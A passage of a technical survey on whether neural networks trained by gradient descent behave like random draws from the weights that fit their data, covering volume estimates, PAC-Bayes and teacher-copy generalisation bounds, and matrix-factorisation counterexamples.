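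The average is correct in theory, but in practice it comes out far too small, because a few long directions contain most of the volume and random directions miss them. For example, in a million dimensions, an ellipsoid with half of its axes extending 1 from the centre and half extending 10 has 10^500,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. In a random direction, its edge is about 1.41 from the centre, so a typical estimate is only about 10^148,000 times the volume of the ball. Sampling a few thousand more directions hardly changes that.

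Large overestimates are extremely unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its expected value is the true volume, so the probability that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m). This makes it a reliable lower bound on the volume. Scherlis and Belrose raised the bound by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

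The Pythia figure is thus a lower bound on the probability, which could be many orders of magnitude larger. It is equivalent to a reduction of nearly 12 factors of ten for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. The region's location, as well as its size, may contribute to this reduction, because a Gaussian gives very little probability to weights much larger than its standard deviation.

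Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute volume estimates. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 normally and another with an extra incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. Both had low loss on the ordinary training data, but the second generalised worse and ended with a smaller estimated volume around it. Its estimated volume was larger than the first's for much of training, and fell below it at about the point where the second network's performance on new images got clearly worse.

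They also give a formula for comparing two groups of networks, A and B, with similarly low training loss:

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

Density here means how many times more often training ends at a given point than a random draw would land there, averaged over the group. If training sampled in proportion to volume, the density ratio would be 1. In the two-weight network with one training example, "always 1" has three times the volume of "flip the input". Gradient descent that stops at the first fit ends at "always 1" only 5/3 times as often, so the density ratio is 5/9. Volume affects the odds more than density does there, but if training continues, every run ends at "always 1" and volume no longer explains the odds.

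Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, which would allow a direct test of whether trained networks behave like random samples. Their experiments estimate only the volume around individual networks.

### More data, smaller volumes

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses a similar estimator to study why small training sets lead to poor generalisation. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them. So some networks fit those 60 images and generalise very well, but training on only the 60 images doesn't find them.

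Fan and colleagues trained networks on training sets of different sizes, then measured the region around each network in which the loss on a small training set stayed below 0.1. When the small set had 60 images, the region was largest around the networks trained on only those images. These networks had a test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000 images, so the networks that generalised best occupied smaller regions. The same pattern held for CIFAR-10.

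Adding training images shrank nearly all the regions. Those around networks trained on few images shrank fastest, then disappeared once these networks no longer fitted the data. In the image tasks, at each training set size, the networks trained on that many images had larger regions than networks trained on more. The regions' radius in the longest direction fell as a power of the number of images. For the standard MNIST network the power was −0.18, so a thousand times as many images divided this radius by about 3.5. With n weights, that reduces the volume by a factor of about 3.5ⁿ.

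We would expect this if gradient descent tends to reach large regions. It counts against the simpler idea that a flatter solution always generalises better. Networks trained on extra images with wrong labels also had small regions, so a small region isn't a sign of good generalisation either.

The pattern did not always hold for two tasks, separating points on a spiral and modular arithmetic. When the training set was large enough, training sometimes produced networks with smaller regions than networks trained on more data had. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, which together take up more volume than the few large ones. The differences were also no bigger than those between repeated runs.

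That explanation is hard to test with a method that measures one region at a time, because the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all regions that generalise well. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Scherlis and Belrose count the regions.

Some of the regions are easy to count. Reordering the neurons in a layer of 1,000 gives more than 10^2,567 copies of the same network in other parts of weight space. These copies have little effect on comparisons between two networks of the same architecture, since both normally have the same number of them. They also barely change the Pythia figure, because a few thousand factors of ten are negligible next to 360 million.

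### Rare clusters that algorithms can find

An optimiser may also miss most of the fitting volume because the weights there are too hard to reach. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues describe this in single-layer networks with weights of +1 or −1 in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance in Neural Networks with Discrete Synapses* (2015). Most weight settings that fit the data are isolated, meaning you have to flip many weights at once to reach another that fits.

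To see why, suppose a threshold unit with 10,000 such weights, chosen at random, labelled 5,000 training examples, with inputs from a distribution that is the same in every direction. A unit that differs from it in d weights has an error of arccos(1 − d/5,000)/π. With one weight flipped, the error is 0.64%, and the chance of fitting all 5,000 examples is about 10^(−14). There are 10,000 ways to flip one weight, so the expected number of units one flip away that fit all the examples is about 10^(−10). The expected number between 1 and 15 flips away is still below 10^(−6).

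The same figures hold around a random unit that fits the data, because the unit that produced the labels was itself drawn at random and, given the examples, is equally likely to be any of the units that fit. A typical fitting unit therefore has no close neighbours that also fit.

Simple algorithms find weights that fit, although we would expect a search that changes a few weights at a time to have great difficulty finding isolated settings. Baldassi and colleagues showed that the weights these algorithms find lie in dense clusters of fitting settings. These clusters make up a vanishing share of all fitting settings, so an analysis that counts every setting equally doesn't detect them. They detected the clusters by counting settings with many fitting neighbours more heavily. Settings in the clusters also generalised better than typical ones.

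Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) later proved part of this in *Binary Perceptron*. They showed that a rare, connected cluster exists when there are few enough examples per weight, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it.

Sampling uniformly from the weights that fit the data would almost never land in these clusters. In such a problem, even a perfect estimate of the error distribution would describe networks that practical algorithms almost never find. Pakman and colleagues also used weights of ±1, so this may explain some of the gap they found between typical and trained networks. But their networks had several layers and learned real images, so the single-layer theory doesn't apply directly.

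The result's implications for continuous weights are less clear. For a single threshold unit, the continuous weights that fit a training set form one connected region, so none of them are isolated. In deeper networks, the fitting region can still have narrow and wide parts, and an optimiser may end up in the wide parts more often than their share of the volume would predict.

### Sampling around a pretrained model

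Random guessing works far better if it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of pretrained language models and tested the altered models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They define the solution density as the probability that the noise raises the model's score by at least some margin m:

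δ(m) = P(score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m),

where θ is the pretrained weights and each component of the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.005. For Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with the size of the model. Most improvements were specialised, so noise that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which tries thousands of random changes, keeps the ones that score best on a small set of examples, and has the resulting models vote on each answer. With 50 models voting, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. They caution that some of the gains came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

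RandOpt resembles Guess and Check but samples from a very different distribution, adding random noise to pretrained weights. This distribution is a legitimate prior for a new task because it doesn't depend on that task's examples. But it already reflects the pretraining data and the effects of gradient descent during pretraining, so a high density of solutions around the pretrained weights is not evidence that the architecture alone makes good solutions common.

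The noise also covers only a tiny part of the initialization distribution. For a model with half a billion weights and an initial standard deviation of 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 would cover roughly one part in 10 to the power of 300 million. Good solutions could fill half of that region, and sampling from the initialization distribution would still not detect them.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect of pretraining in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They made 1,000 random changes to its weights and checked whether any of the resulting networks could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the predictions, and none produced a good solution. After pretraining on waves, lines and several other shapes, the changes produced a variety of plausible continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on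 lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so there was little left to improve.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer the explanation that the pretrained model already has the abilities the new task needs, and that adapting it mostly switches them on. They tested this by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the layer's output for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised mean accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to each weight matrix.

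They also split LoRA's effect into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. The constant part alone kept 85% of the gain on these tasks, but only 74% when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that pretraining could not have taught it. If a constant shift is often enough to produce useful behaviour, random noise could plausibly push a model in the right direction sometimes.

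Even under this prior, RandOpt's results don't show that fine-tuned models behave like random samples. Gan and Isola compared average scores, and RandOpt's scores came from a vote among selected models. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a model many times, collect randomly altered models that do equally well on the same training examples, and compare how often each group gives each pattern of answers to new questions.

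## Proving generalisation from the volume of fitting weights

Experiments on random networks that fit their training data cover only small networks or small training sets. Theorems can cover larger cases if we know the probability p that a random draw of weights computes the correct function. If the training set is large compared with ln(1/p), nearly all random networks that fit it must have a low true error, however many weights they have.

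### Why the number of weights drops out

Guess and Check could draw its list of random networks before anyone collects the training data. The correct function fits every training set, so the search stops no later than the first network on the list that computes it. If a random network computes the correct function with probability p, reaching that first network takes 1/p draws on average, and at most 3/p draws about 95% of the time. Guess and Check therefore almost always returns one of the first 3/p networks on a list that doesn't depend on the data.

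A network is bad if its true error is at least ε. As in the learning-curve formula, a bad network fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that the first 3/p networks include a bad one that fits all N examples is therefore at most (3/p)e^(−εN), which is small once εN is somewhat larger than ln(1/p).

Buzaglo and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, Guess and Check returns a network with a true error below ε if

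N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The theorem requires p to be below 1/2 and δ below 1/5. The number of weights doesn't appear in its bound, so adding weights affects the bound only by changing the logarithm of p. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, 2,414 examples are enough if p is one in 10^100, and 4,716 are enough if p is one in 10^200.

For the threshold unit with uniform weights and AND as the correct rule, p is 1/48. The theorem then requires 60 examples to guarantee an error below 1/4 with 95% confidence. Only AND has an error that low, and as calculated earlier, 15 examples are enough to rule out every other function with the same confidence. Most of the 60 comes from the confidence term, 3 ln(2/δ), which makes up a much smaller share of the total when p is tiny.

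A second version of the theorem is about volume. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the share of the fitting weights with an error of ε or more is below δ, where

δ = 2 exp(−[εN − ln(1/p)] / 6).

If p is one in 10^100 and ε is 10%, this guarantees nothing for 2,300 examples, but for 5,000 examples it guarantees that the bad share is below one in 10^19. The volume hypothesis is therefore true of any task for which p is large enough, but the size of p still has to be determined.

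### The PAC-Bayes bound

For a real task, p is unknown because nobody knows the correct function on every input. P(fit), the chance that a random draw fits the actual training set, is easier to estimate because it depends only on the training examples. It is at least p, since the correct function always fits.

Valle Pérez and colleagues put the success probability into a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about the average error of classifiers drawn from a distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of m examples, the average true error E of the random networks that fit satisfies

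−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/P(fit)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Suppose P(fit) is 10^(−100), there are 1,000 examples, and we want 95% confidence. Then ln(1/P(fit)) is 230.3 and ln(2m/δ) is ln 40,000, or 10.6. Their sum divided by 999 is 0.241, so E is at most 1 − e^(−0.241), or about 0.21.

If random weights gave all 2^1,000 labellings of the examples the same probability, P(fit) would be about 10^(−301) and the bound would be 0.51, which is no better than guessing between two classes. A success probability of 10^(−100) produces the guarantee because it is 10^201 times higher than 10^(−301).

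The bound is close to 1 − P(fit)^(1/m), which is 0.206 here. Each added example multiplies P(fit) by the accuracy of the networks that fit all the earlier ones, so P(fit)^(1/m) is the geometric mean of these accuracies. If the networks become more accurate with more examples, their final error will be below 1 − P(fit)^(1/m), and the bound will be too high.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(fit) with the Gaussian-process approximation described earlier and reported relatively tight bounds that follow the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These bounds are only approximate guarantees for networks of finite width.

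### Which networks the bound covers

E is an average over all the random networks that fit, with each function counted in proportion to its prior probability. With an average of 0.21, up to 43% of the fitting volume could have an error of 50% if the rest had none. A function that occupies a billionth of the fitting volume could be wrong on every new input without noticeably changing the average.

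A single trained network computes one such function, and gradient descent might tend to find functions with little volume. To apply the bound to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume informally that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly. Even then, the bound applies to the average over many training runs, not to the network from one run.

The general PAC-Bayes theorem does allow a distribution concentrated on a single function f, but the bound then uses the prior probability of f instead of P(fit). That probability is usually much smaller, because P(fit) is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that fit. If the trained network's function had a prior probability of 10^(−500), the bound with 1,000 examples would be 0.69.

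The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues improves on results about the average because it holds with high probability for a single random draw from the fitting weights. It still does not cover a single network trained by an optimiser.

### Counting copies of a small network

Buzaglo and colleagues calculate a minimum for p to get a guarantee from the architecture alone. They assume that a small teacher network computes the correct function, and they count the ways a larger network can contain a copy of the teacher. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The activation function must output zero for an input of zero, as ReLU does.

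A network with ten inputs, 20 hidden neurons, one output and no biases has 220 weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher has two hidden neurons. The larger network computes the same function if its first two neurons have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other 18 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 20 incoming and 20 outgoing weights, and the other 180 can take any allowed values. So p is at least 3^(−40), or about 8 in 10^20.

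The theorem then guarantees an error below 10% with 95% confidence after 551 examples. A traditional bound that treats all 3^220 weight settings as different functions requires 2,447 examples. The count of fitting weight settings is also conservative, because the teacher's neurons could occupy any two of the 20 positions.

The copy still has to fix more weights in a wider network. Each extra hidden neuron adds 11 weights, and the copy fixes one of them. With 200 hidden neurons, the copy fixes 220 of the 2,200 weights.

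The copy must fix more values in deeper networks, because the copied neurons must also take no input from the extra neurons in the previous layer. Between two layers of 1,000 neurons, with ten teacher neurons in each, the copy fixes 10,010 values out of about a million. If each neuron also has its own scale factor, setting that factor to zero switches the neuron off, and the copy fixes only 2,100 values. Common techniques such as batch normalisation include scale factors like these.

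The number of examples required for the guarantee depends on the precision of the weights through ln Q. Ignoring the confidence term, 32-bit weights require 16 times as many examples as 2-bit weights.

The argument depends on redundancy, which Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate with computer code. Suppose every program is a string of C bits and a computer ignores everything after the first "END". A program that needs 50 bits has 2^(C − 50) versions, so a random string produces it with probability at least 2^(−50), whatever C is. If we instead drew uniformly from the distinct programs of up to C bits, each would have about the same tiny probability, and the number of examples needed would depend on C.

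Real tasks may not have small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for the guarantee to match the known errors of image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, the teacher could have at most one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights of 2 bits each. For ResNet50, which has an error of 25%, it could have at most one twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but nobody has shown that one can do the task, and standard training might not find it even if it exists. The calculation also applies a theorem about two-class problems to a task with many classes.

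The proof is harder for continuous weights, because the probability of drawing an exact copy of the teacher is zero. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues require only that the random network agree with the teacher on the training set. Each copied neuron's weights can then point anywhere in a narrow cone around the teacher's. The width of the cone depends on how far the training inputs lie from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons switch on. On Gaussian inputs, they found this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the continuous version gave no better guarantee than the discrete one.

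### Label noise and loss-weighted sampling

The argument fails when training examples are mislabelled, because the correct function no longer fits them and the search can skip it. Madhow and Wang describe two earlier extensions. One, *Provable tempered overfitting of minimal nets and typical nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024), handles noisy labels in two-class problems, but only for networks with binary weights. Overfitting is "tempered" when fitting the noise raises the error above the lowest possible level but doesn't make the network useless.

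Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The size of teachers as a measure of data complexity*, reformulate the proof of Buzaglo and colleagues. They also consider drawing networks from a Boltzmann distribution (also called the Gibbs distribution) instead of keeping only those that fit. Under this distribution, a network's probability falls exponentially as its training loss rises.

### Deep networks with continuous weights

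Madhow and Wang prove a guarantee for ReLU networks of any depth with numerical outputs and weights drawn uniformly from [−M, M]. A network fits if each output on the training set is within a tolerance τ of the label. Its true error is the probability of missing the correct value by more than τ on a new input. The teacher has width w and depth d, and its output must be within τ/2 of the correct function everywhere. The random network has width W and depth D.

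They compare two volumes directly. A weight setting with a true error above t fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so on average at most that share of the box is both bad and fitting. If the near-copies of the teacher fill a share p of the box, the fitting volume is at least p for every training set. The probability that a random fitting network is bad is therefore at most

e^(−tn) / p.

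The same comparison applied to the threshold unit and AND requires 24 examples instead of 60.

The remaining problem is to find near-copies with positive volume. The proof pads the teacher to depth D with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, then places it inside the larger network. Madhow and Wang call the result a deep lift. For w = 4, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, with ten inputs and one output, the weights fall into three groups.

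| Weights in the deep lift | Allowed range | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the padded teacher | An interval of length ρ next to the teacher's value | 228 |
| Incoming weights and biases that keep the extra neurons at zero | Weights within ρ′ of 0, biases within 2ρ′ of −M | 5,376 |
| Outgoing weights of the extra neurons | Anywhere in [−M, M] | 86,496 |

The extra neurons have strongly negative biases and receive almost no input from the teacher's neurons, so ReLU sets their outputs to zero. Their 86,496 outgoing weights therefore have no effect. These weights contribute the same factor to the volume of the near-copies as to the volume of the whole box, so they cancel in the ratio and only the other 5,604 weights reduce p.

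The teacher's stability determines how small ρ must be. A slight change to one weight changes a neuron's output, and each later layer can multiply that change by up to Mw. With M = 1 and w = 4, three layers can multiply it by 64 and ten layers by about a million. In the worst case, ρ therefore shrinks exponentially as the teacher gets deeper, and ln(1/ρ) grows in proportion to d. The padding layers reduce ρ much less, because they only pass numbers on.

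The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the true error is at most of the order of

wdWD / n,

up to constants and logarithms. For the network in the table, wdWD is 4 × 3 × 100 × 10 = 12,000, compared with 92,100 weights. Nobody has to know the size of the teacher, since the guarantee holds for every teacher that is accurate enough, and the most favourable one sets the bound.

### What the constants and logarithms add

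The proof gives explicit values for these constants. If M is 1, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.1, then ρ is about 5 × 10^(−7) and ρ′ is about 0.0014. The near-copies fill at least a fraction 10^(−16,907) of the box, so ln(1/p) is at most about 38,900. Guaranteeing an error below 10% with 95% confidence then requires about 390,000 examples.

That is four times the number of weights. With 12,000 examples the theorem would guarantee nothing, even though wdWD/n would be 1. A traditional bound that counted every setting of 92,100 weights at 32-bit precision would require about 20 million examples. The theorem therefore requires about 50 times fewer examples, but it doesn't explain why a network of this size might generalise from a few thousand.

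Most of the 38,900 comes from keeping the extra neurons at zero. A larger random network has more of them, so the guarantee gets worse in proportion to both W and D. Madhow and Wang consider this a fairly mild penalty for choosing an architecture that is too large.

A more stable teacher improves the result. For one class of functions, which infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer can represent, the teacher can be a deep, narrow network that carries a fresh copy of the input through every layer. Small changes then add up instead of multiplying, and ln q, the logarithmic factor in the bound, no longer grows in proportion to the teacher's depth.

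For general smooth functions, the guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. With ten inputs and a smoothness of two, which roughly means bounded second derivatives, the guaranteed average error falls as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as much data.

Some rules have no teacher that is accurate everywhere. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so none can closely match a rule near a boundary where it jumps from 0 to 1. Madhow and Wang therefore also prove a version in which the teacher can fail on a small share of inputs. That share, multiplied by W, adds to the error bound. For a rule that depends on which side of a flat boundary an input lies, the bound still falls roughly as WD/n.

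### Corrupted labels

Suppose that an adversary sees the training inputs and changes up to m of the n labels by a limited amount. Networks must still fit the changed labels, but the true error measures disagreement with the original rule. Madhow and Wang prove a guarantee of the order of

W(wD + m)d / n,

again up to constants and logarithms.

The teacher alone no longer fits the training data, so the proof adds a component that memorises the corrupted examples. For each one, four neurons form a narrow bump that corrects the teacher's output there and is zero at every other training input. Spreading the bumps over D layers keeps the combined network narrow. The construction shows only that the volume of fitting weights is large enough, and a random network that fits need not contain this component.

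The bumps must be very narrow to avoid neighbouring examples, which requires large weights. With 1,000 examples, a first input coordinate uniform between −1 and 1, label changes of up to 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem needs M to be at least 60 million. The bound depends on M only through a logarithm, but no one initialises a network with weights that large.

If a constant share of the labels is corrupted, the guaranteed error stops falling at roughly W times that share, ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 100, corrupting 1% of the labels makes that product 1, so the guarantee is useful only when corrupted labels are much rarer or the network is narrower. Madhow and Wang also note that this result holds for a suitably chosen training set size and a depth that grows with it. As n increases further, the logarithms eventually make the bound diverge.

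The classification version extends to loss-weighted sampling among networks that fit. A network that labels every example correctly gives the right class a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of classes, so its average cross-entropy loss lies between 0 and ln s. Giving each network a weight of e^(−β × loss) can therefore raise the probability of a bad network by at most a factor of s^β. This adds β ln s to the numerator of the bound, which comes to only 230 with ten classes and β = 100. But in an ordinary Bayesian calculation β equals n, and the extra term alone would keep the bound above ln 2, or 0.69, no matter how large the training set was.

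The main limitation they give is that uniform sampling from the fitting weights is an unrealistic way to learn. The result doesn't show that gradient descent finds typical fitting networks.

### Where random fitting weights fail

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that Guess and Check can fail completely in matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, when there are fewer measurements than entries. The unknown matrix has low rank, so every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row.

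The model is a product of d weight matrices, possibly with an activation between them. Its width k is the size of the inner matrices. Guess and Check draws weights until the product reproduces the training measurements closely enough. The test uses measurements in directions perpendicular to all the training measurements.

A two-by-two matrix shows why greater width makes generalisation worse. With two weight matrices and a width of one, each entry is a product u_i v_j, so three entries determine the fourth. With a width of k, each entry is a sum of k such products, scaled to keep its typical size constant. As k grows, the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables, so the first three become useless for predicting the fourth.

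The first theorem applies to matrices of any size and to antisymmetric activations, such as tanh or no activation. It shows that, as the width grows, the chance that a product fitting the training data does well on the test approaches the chance for a random product drawn without any training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of the order of 1/√k.

Gradient descent can succeed in the same setting. An earlier theorem shows this for products of two matrices with no activation. If the measurements roughly preserve the lengths of low-rank matrices, gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the unknown matrix with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. The researchers believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

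Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction grows much faster than the others, so the product is close to rank one. The second theorem assumes that the unknown matrix has rank one and length one, that there is no activation, and that each random product is rescaled to length one. Under these assumptions, the chance that a fitting product does badly on the test is at most of order 1/d.

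Experiments agreed with both theorems. They used five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, with each setting repeated eight times. With two weight matrices, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than a product of random, untrained matrices. At a fixed width of five, it improved with depth, and its performance approached that of gradient descent. Leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover, showed the same trends. With ordinary ReLU, Guess and Check needed too many draws to test.

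The first theorem uses a fixed threshold for how closely the product must match the measurements, so it leaves open whether a stricter threshold at each width would let Guess and Check generalise. A further result addresses this, but under much stronger assumptions. Neither theorem specifies its constants, so they don't show how wide or deep a network must be for the effect to appear.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

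The guarantees and the failure in wide networks rest on different assumptions.

| | Madhow and Wang | Matrix factorisation, growing width | Matrix factorisation, growing depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Must grow with width and depth | Fixed | Fixed |
| Activation | ReLU, with biases | Antisymmetric, no biases | None, no biases |
| Weight distribution | Same box at every width | Spread shrinks as width grows | Gaussian, with the product rescaled to length one |
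| Correct rule | A small ReLU network | A low-rank matrix | A rank-one matrix |
| Test | New inputs from the training distribution | Directions absent from training | Directions absent from training |

The most important difference is the size of the training set, n. Madhow and Wang bound the error by a quantity proportional to W/n. If n stays fixed while W grows, the bound eventually exceeds one and guarantees nothing, so a proof that random networks fail in that limit can't contradict it.

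The 1/p argument also applies to matrix factorisation, but it requires too many examples to be useful. In the limit of infinite width, a random five-by-five product has 25 independent Gaussian entries. If each has a standard deviation of one, the chance that all 25 are within 0.1 of the correct values is below one in 10^27. The argument would then need more than 600 examples to prove an error below 10%, although 25 independent measurements determine the whole matrix.

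The same failure needn't occur in ordinary ReLU networks, because they use a different activation. Each column of the product is a network's output for one input, and these inputs are perpendicular to each other. With an antisymmetric activation, a hidden neuron's average output is zero, and in a very wide network the outputs for perpendicular inputs become independent. ReLU neurons have positive average outputs, so their outputs for different inputs remain correlated. With either activation, outputs for similar inputs remain correlated, so fitting some photographs can still provide information about others. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that wider random networks did about as well as narrower ones on image tasks.

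Whether depth helps depends on the unknown matrix. A five-by-five matrix of rank one and length one has only eight degrees of freedom, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it. If the unknown matrix instead had two equally strong patterns, any rank-one matrix would miss at least half of its squared length. Random products would come close to the unknown matrix less often as the depth grew, p would fall towards zero, and Guess and Check would need more examples.
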